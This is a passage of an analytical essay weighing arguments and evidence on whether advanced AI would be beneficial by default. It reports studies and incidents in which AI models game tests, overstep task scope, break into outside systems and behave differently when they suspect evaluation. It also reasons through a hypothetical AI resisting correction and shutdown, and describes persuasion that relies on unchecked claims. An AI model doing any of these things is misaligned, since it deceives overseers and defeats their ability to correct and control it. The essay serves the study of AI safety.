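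Hanson accepts part of this picture. In the Quillette essay he grants that AIs might slowly accumulate more wealth than humans by being more patient or productive, and that humans might then no longer be central to running civilization. This troubles him less than it does its critics, provided the AIs earn their position under the rules that people now apply to one another. He proposes insurance in case AI suddenly takes most jobs, which would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of the assets AI needs, such as hardware, energy and land. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues largely about how bad such a future would be, which claim 3 does not address.

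A more damaging objection is that the owners of AI systems would still receive the profits and decide how to spend them, so power might pass to a few people instead of to machines. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee closely. Nobody has yet been able to test this prediction about very advanced systems. Another difficulty, noted in the 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give voters time to change the tax system or restrict what companies may delegate to AI.

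Even if people stayed in charge, some dangers would remain. In a talk on why experts disagree about the risk from superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental problem is the power it would confer, whether or not it escapes control, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. AI would then shape the future through what it enabled people to do.

### Persuasion and adoption in 2026

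Soares lists social manipulation as one way an AI could gain an advantage, and researchers have now compared AI's persuasiveness with that of skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

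Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

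In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. This counts slightly against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

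The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Covert persuasion was much less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, one used an ordinary chatbot, and one used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, compared with 21 for the open conversation. Since chatbots cannot force people into such conversations, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably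 overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency could be using it.

AI is therefore more persuasive than most experts once someone agrees to listen, but it has not shown that it can sway a whole population. An AI seeking a decisive advantage might need to win over only a few people with access to money or computers, and average shifts in political opinion are poor evidence of whether it could.

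Figures on the wider economy fit the prediction of slow diffusion. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), found that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth was at the low end of its range over the past two years. Neither source measures AI's influence exactly, because a business counts as a user whether it relies on AI all day or tries it occasionally, and many other things affect productivity.

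The figures suggest that gradual disempowerment, if it is coming, is at an early stage. They are much weaker evidence against a takeover, because a laboratory or an army could gain a decisive advantage while most businesses have barely begun to use AI.

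## Claim 4: whether such AI would be beneficial by default

Soares's fourth claim is that AI won't aim to benefit people by default, which matters a great deal if its decisions are going to shape the future. He contrasts this with the hopeful view that people have become more peaceful and tolerant as they have become smarter, so smarter AI should also understand human values better and act on them better.

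### The cancer machine

Soares accepts that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what people want, but he argues that it might not do it. A good con artist, for example, understands the victim's wishes very well but doesn't act on them.

The next step concerns an AI that can rewrite its own code. Such a machine might examine the goal it was given and swap it for a better one. Soares asks how it would choose, and answers that it can only use the goals it has now. Let *U* be the score that its present goal gives to an outcome. The machine will change its goal only if

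E[*U* | change] > E[*U* | no change],

where E stands for the average it expects. If its goal is to cure cancer, it will adopt a new goal only if it predicts that doing so will help to cure cancer. The merits of the new goal don't enter into the comparison.

Soares imagines a machine whose shortest path to a world without cancer involves kidnapping people for experiments and resisting alteration, because alteration would slow it down. In his 2017 talk he quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who argues that a system maximizing a score will often push anything the score leaves out to an extreme. If the score counts tumours but not consent, the machine will override anyone's consent for a slightly better chance of a cure.

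Whether the AI resists also depends on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose it expects a 90% chance of a cure if it keeps its goal, 60% if programmers rewrite the goal to respect consent, and zero if it resists and fails, because they would then shut it down. Resisting improves the chance of a cure only if the AI would succeed more than two-thirds of the time. A machine too weak to do that would let the programmers go ahead, and so would a machine that valued correction for its own sake, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them obey.

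The argument assumes a machine that ranks its options only by their outcomes. If the machine's goals are good, the argument also works in people's favour, because the machine would protect those goals too. A machine whose present goals included accepting correction would accept it. Researchers call this disposition *corrigibility*, and in 2017 Soares reported that MIRI had not found a satisfactory way to specify it formally. One attempt gave the machine the same expected score whether or not people pressed its off switch. That removed any reason to tamper with the switch, but also any reason to keep it working, so the machine would be willing to approve an update that deleted the switch.

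### From possible goals to likely ones

So far the argument shows only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible and so allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare. Some moral realists reject even that thesis because they expect an intelligent enough mind to discover what is truly worth pursuing and then pursue it. But the discovery would change the machine's behavior only if how it makes decisions already gave weight to moral truth.

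Claim 4 needs a further premise about which goals AI development tends to produce. In 2025 MIRI proposed one, that most possible goals would be very bad for people, and compared the situation to a lottery in which most tickets lose. This premise would be enough if developers picked a goal at random, but they choose the training data, test the results and discard what they don't like.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar point in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, using the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, yet nobody concludes that the colleague is probably a poisoner. The missing premise therefore has to be that the methods people use to give AI its goals tend to produce different goals from the ones intended, even when people are trying to get them right, and that the difference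 is large enough to cause harm.

### Programmed goals and trained goals

In 2015 Soares supported Claim 4 by writing that "computers do exactly what you programmed them to do". On this view, developers have to write down what they want, and the machine ignores whatever they leave out. His 2017 talk illustrated the problem with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full, it will keep fetching water even when that probability reaches 99.9%, because more effort could still raise it.

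The sentence is true of computer hardware but misleading about modern AI. Developers write a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers until a network does well on the training tasks. The computer follows that program exactly, but nobody writes the network's goals, and no line of code specifies how the network should cure cancer. So the sentence doesn't show that AI will follow a badly written goal to the letter. It also doesn't support Soares's remark that anyone who wants compassion has to program it in, because a network might pick up something like compassion from human writing.

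Soares had begun to rebuild the argument by 2017. Natural selection, he said, optimized human brains only for passing on genes. People nevertheless ended up valuing love, justice, beauty and good food, which had gone along with reproductive success on the ancestral savanna. When circumstances changed, pursuing these goals no longer went along with reproducing, and people invented birth control. He expected something similar from *gradient descent*, the usual method of training a network by adjusting its numbers step by step. By default, the AI would acquire a goal that closely matched the intended one during training but diverged sharply from it in new surroundings or when the AI had many more options.

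The difficulty of giving an AI the intended goal became central to MIRI's 2025 case. Developers "grow" AI, and they can train it only on behaviour they can measure. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Similarly, a tiger can learn not to eat its trainer without wanting the trainer to live. MIRI distinguishes choosing the right goal, called *outer alignment*, from getting any chosen goal into the AI, called *inner alignment*, and regards inner alignment as the more fundamental problem. The cancer machine had the goal its programmers gave it, but MIRI now doubts that developers could give an AI the goal they chose.

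The new version fixes the flaw in the old one because it is about how people make AI. It also makes claim 4 a largely empirical question about how trained systems behave in situations their training did not cover.

### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, thinks evolution tells us roughly nothing about how hard alignment is. Natural selection acts on the genome, which determines how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Selection cannot write values into the brain, so each generation has to learn its own. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that hold what the network has learned.

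Modern people are therefore more like a new copy of the same learning system, trained on different data, than like an AI that behaves well in training and then goes wrong. Ice cream, for example, did not exist in the ancestral environment, but people like it because eating it activates their reward circuits, which makes them seek it out again. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI for bad actions, though he doesn't claim this is easy. He adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make them care about it. By contrast, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about human values when developers start to shape its conduct.

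Barnett and colleagues make the same comparison and conclude that "you do get what you train for". A person raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Pope is right that the analogy doesn't establish how likely misaligned goals are. It shows little more than that a process optimizing for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. But precise control over the weights doesn't help developers who reward the wrong thing by mistake. If a coding model is rewarded for passing tests, and cheating passes them, gradient descent will train it to cheat. On Pope's account, strange and unpredictable goals are less likely, but models could still easily learn bad behavior from flawed rewards.

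### Barnett's dispute with MIRI

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models should make MIRI more optimistic. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he accepts that MIRI never expected AI to misunderstand human values. But he recalls its writers treating it as hard to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. In his view, GPT-4 came close, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. It also did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett did not expect AI in the near future to fail badly at tasks like filling a cauldron.

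Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgments. He said the hard part was always shaping what it prefers, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder however well the AI can predict them. Another participant said that a program could already consult human values by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answered, which nobody regards as progress on alignment.

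Barnett answered that he was talking about conduct, since GPT-4 both understood people's intentions and carried them out. A better reply to him drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which predicted that AI would seem safer as it grew smarter, until it became capable enough to turn on people. Barnett thought this would be a valid rebuttal only if today's models were pretending to be benevolent, and he saw no sign of that. But pretence isn't necessary. Bostrom also imagined an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy, which behaves well until it is clever enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

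The disagreement is over how often an AI with the wrong goals would behave well while it was weak. Suppose an AI with the right goals would behave well 99% of the time. If an AI with the wrong goals would do so 90% of the time, good behaviour is only slight evidence that an AI has the right goals. If it would do so about 30% of the time, good behaviour is fairly strong evidence. Barnett has the better case for today's models, because most faulty goals would probably show up in clumsy behaviour long before an AI could plan a betrayal. MIRI is still right that good behaviour in these models is much weaker evidence about a system with options that no earlier system had.

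### Tigers, dogs and people

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI will develop alien preferences. Their evidence includes a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and recognizably human, and point out that Hitler was a real person.

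A reader of their essay objected that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That is enough to defend claim 4, which doesn't depend on AI having alien motives. Conversely, as *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues, an AI with motives quite unlike a person's can be safe, provided those motives lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Human-like failures do count against MIRI's more extreme view that AI will end up with goals that have nothing to do with people and will almost certainly kill them all.

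The blogger Peter McCluskey takes a position in between. In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), he agrees that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, and that AI might well conquer people if they are careless about its goals. But he thinks AI training will soon look more like training dogs than tigers, and dogs have a much better record of staying loyal in new situations. The comparison is a little optimistic, since people have bred dogs for loyalty for thousands of years and dogs, unlike a superintelligence, are less intelligent than people.

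McCluskey is about 70% confident that the field already has the basic ideas it needs for alignment. One is to make corrigibility the AI's only goal, because he thinks MIRI ran into trouble by combining it with other goals. Another is to build AI with short-term, tool-like goals. He is much less confident that companies will pick the right ideas.

### Two meanings of "by default"

Some of these disputes persist because "by default" can mean two things. Soares uses it to mean a world where no one works on AI's goals. It can also mean a world where companies do only the alignment work they would do anyway to sell a product people like and avoid scandals.

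| Objection | If nobody works on AI's goals | If companies do their usual work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 follows people's intentions (Barnett) | Barely relevant, since OpenAI trained it to do so | Strong for today's models, weaker for far more capable ones |
| Training shapes values more directly than evolution did (Pope) | Little force, since somebody has to choose what to reward | Strong if the data and rewards are good |
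| Failures are rare and look human (Barnett and colleagues) | Little force, since the models had alignment training | Makes alien goals less likely, but not harm |
| The basic ideas already exist (McCluskey) | No force, and he accepts the danger | Depends on whether companies use them |

If "by default" means without deliberate work on alignment, as Soares intends, his claim that such AI won't be beneficial by default is probably true, and few of his critics deny it. A network trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, so companies train it much further before releasing it. Donors and governments need to know what happens by default in another sense, without their involvement. If commercial pressure produces enough alignment work by itself, they have little to add.

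### How trained models behave

Nearly all the evidence comes from models that have had the usual alignment work. Some of it concerns *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

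Fine-tuning can produce misaligned answers even without malicious examples. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, describes two models fine-tuned on harmless data, one on aesthetic preferences and the other on scatological ones. Each model answered eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues 150 times each, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) from the first model and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) from the second were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code.

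This supports MIRI's view that training can change more than developers intend, although some low scores may reflect bad taste more than bad intentions. The effect also seems partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

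Models can also start to misbehave without any further training. One form of misbehaviour is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task it stands for. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, along with instructions not to cheat. When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

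The models' weights never changed, so the agents were responding to what they saw and had not acquired new goals through training. The setting was also narrow. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. So a company's ordinary work can be enough to prevent cheating on a test like this, but Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

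Agents have cheated outside such experiments too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had to prove theorems in Lean. One discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining a theorem's symbols, and others found the fraudulent proofs in a shared library. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Bad influence may not explain all of this, because the agents would probably not have found the message board they shared unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

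The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

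Barnett and colleagues expect companies to fix such faults from one version to the next. They argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released each model, observed problems and patched them. But to check before release whether a fix has worked, a developer has to test the new model, which may detect that it is being tested.

This seems to be happening more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November. Test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

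Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 3% of all test scenarios, but never in those where it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of the scenarios, it misbehaves in about 5% of the rest. If it suspects one in 90%, it misbehaves in 30% of the rest. A real model may well suspect a test and act no differently. Even so, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is good evidence of how a model behaves when tested, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it were sure that nobody was testing it.
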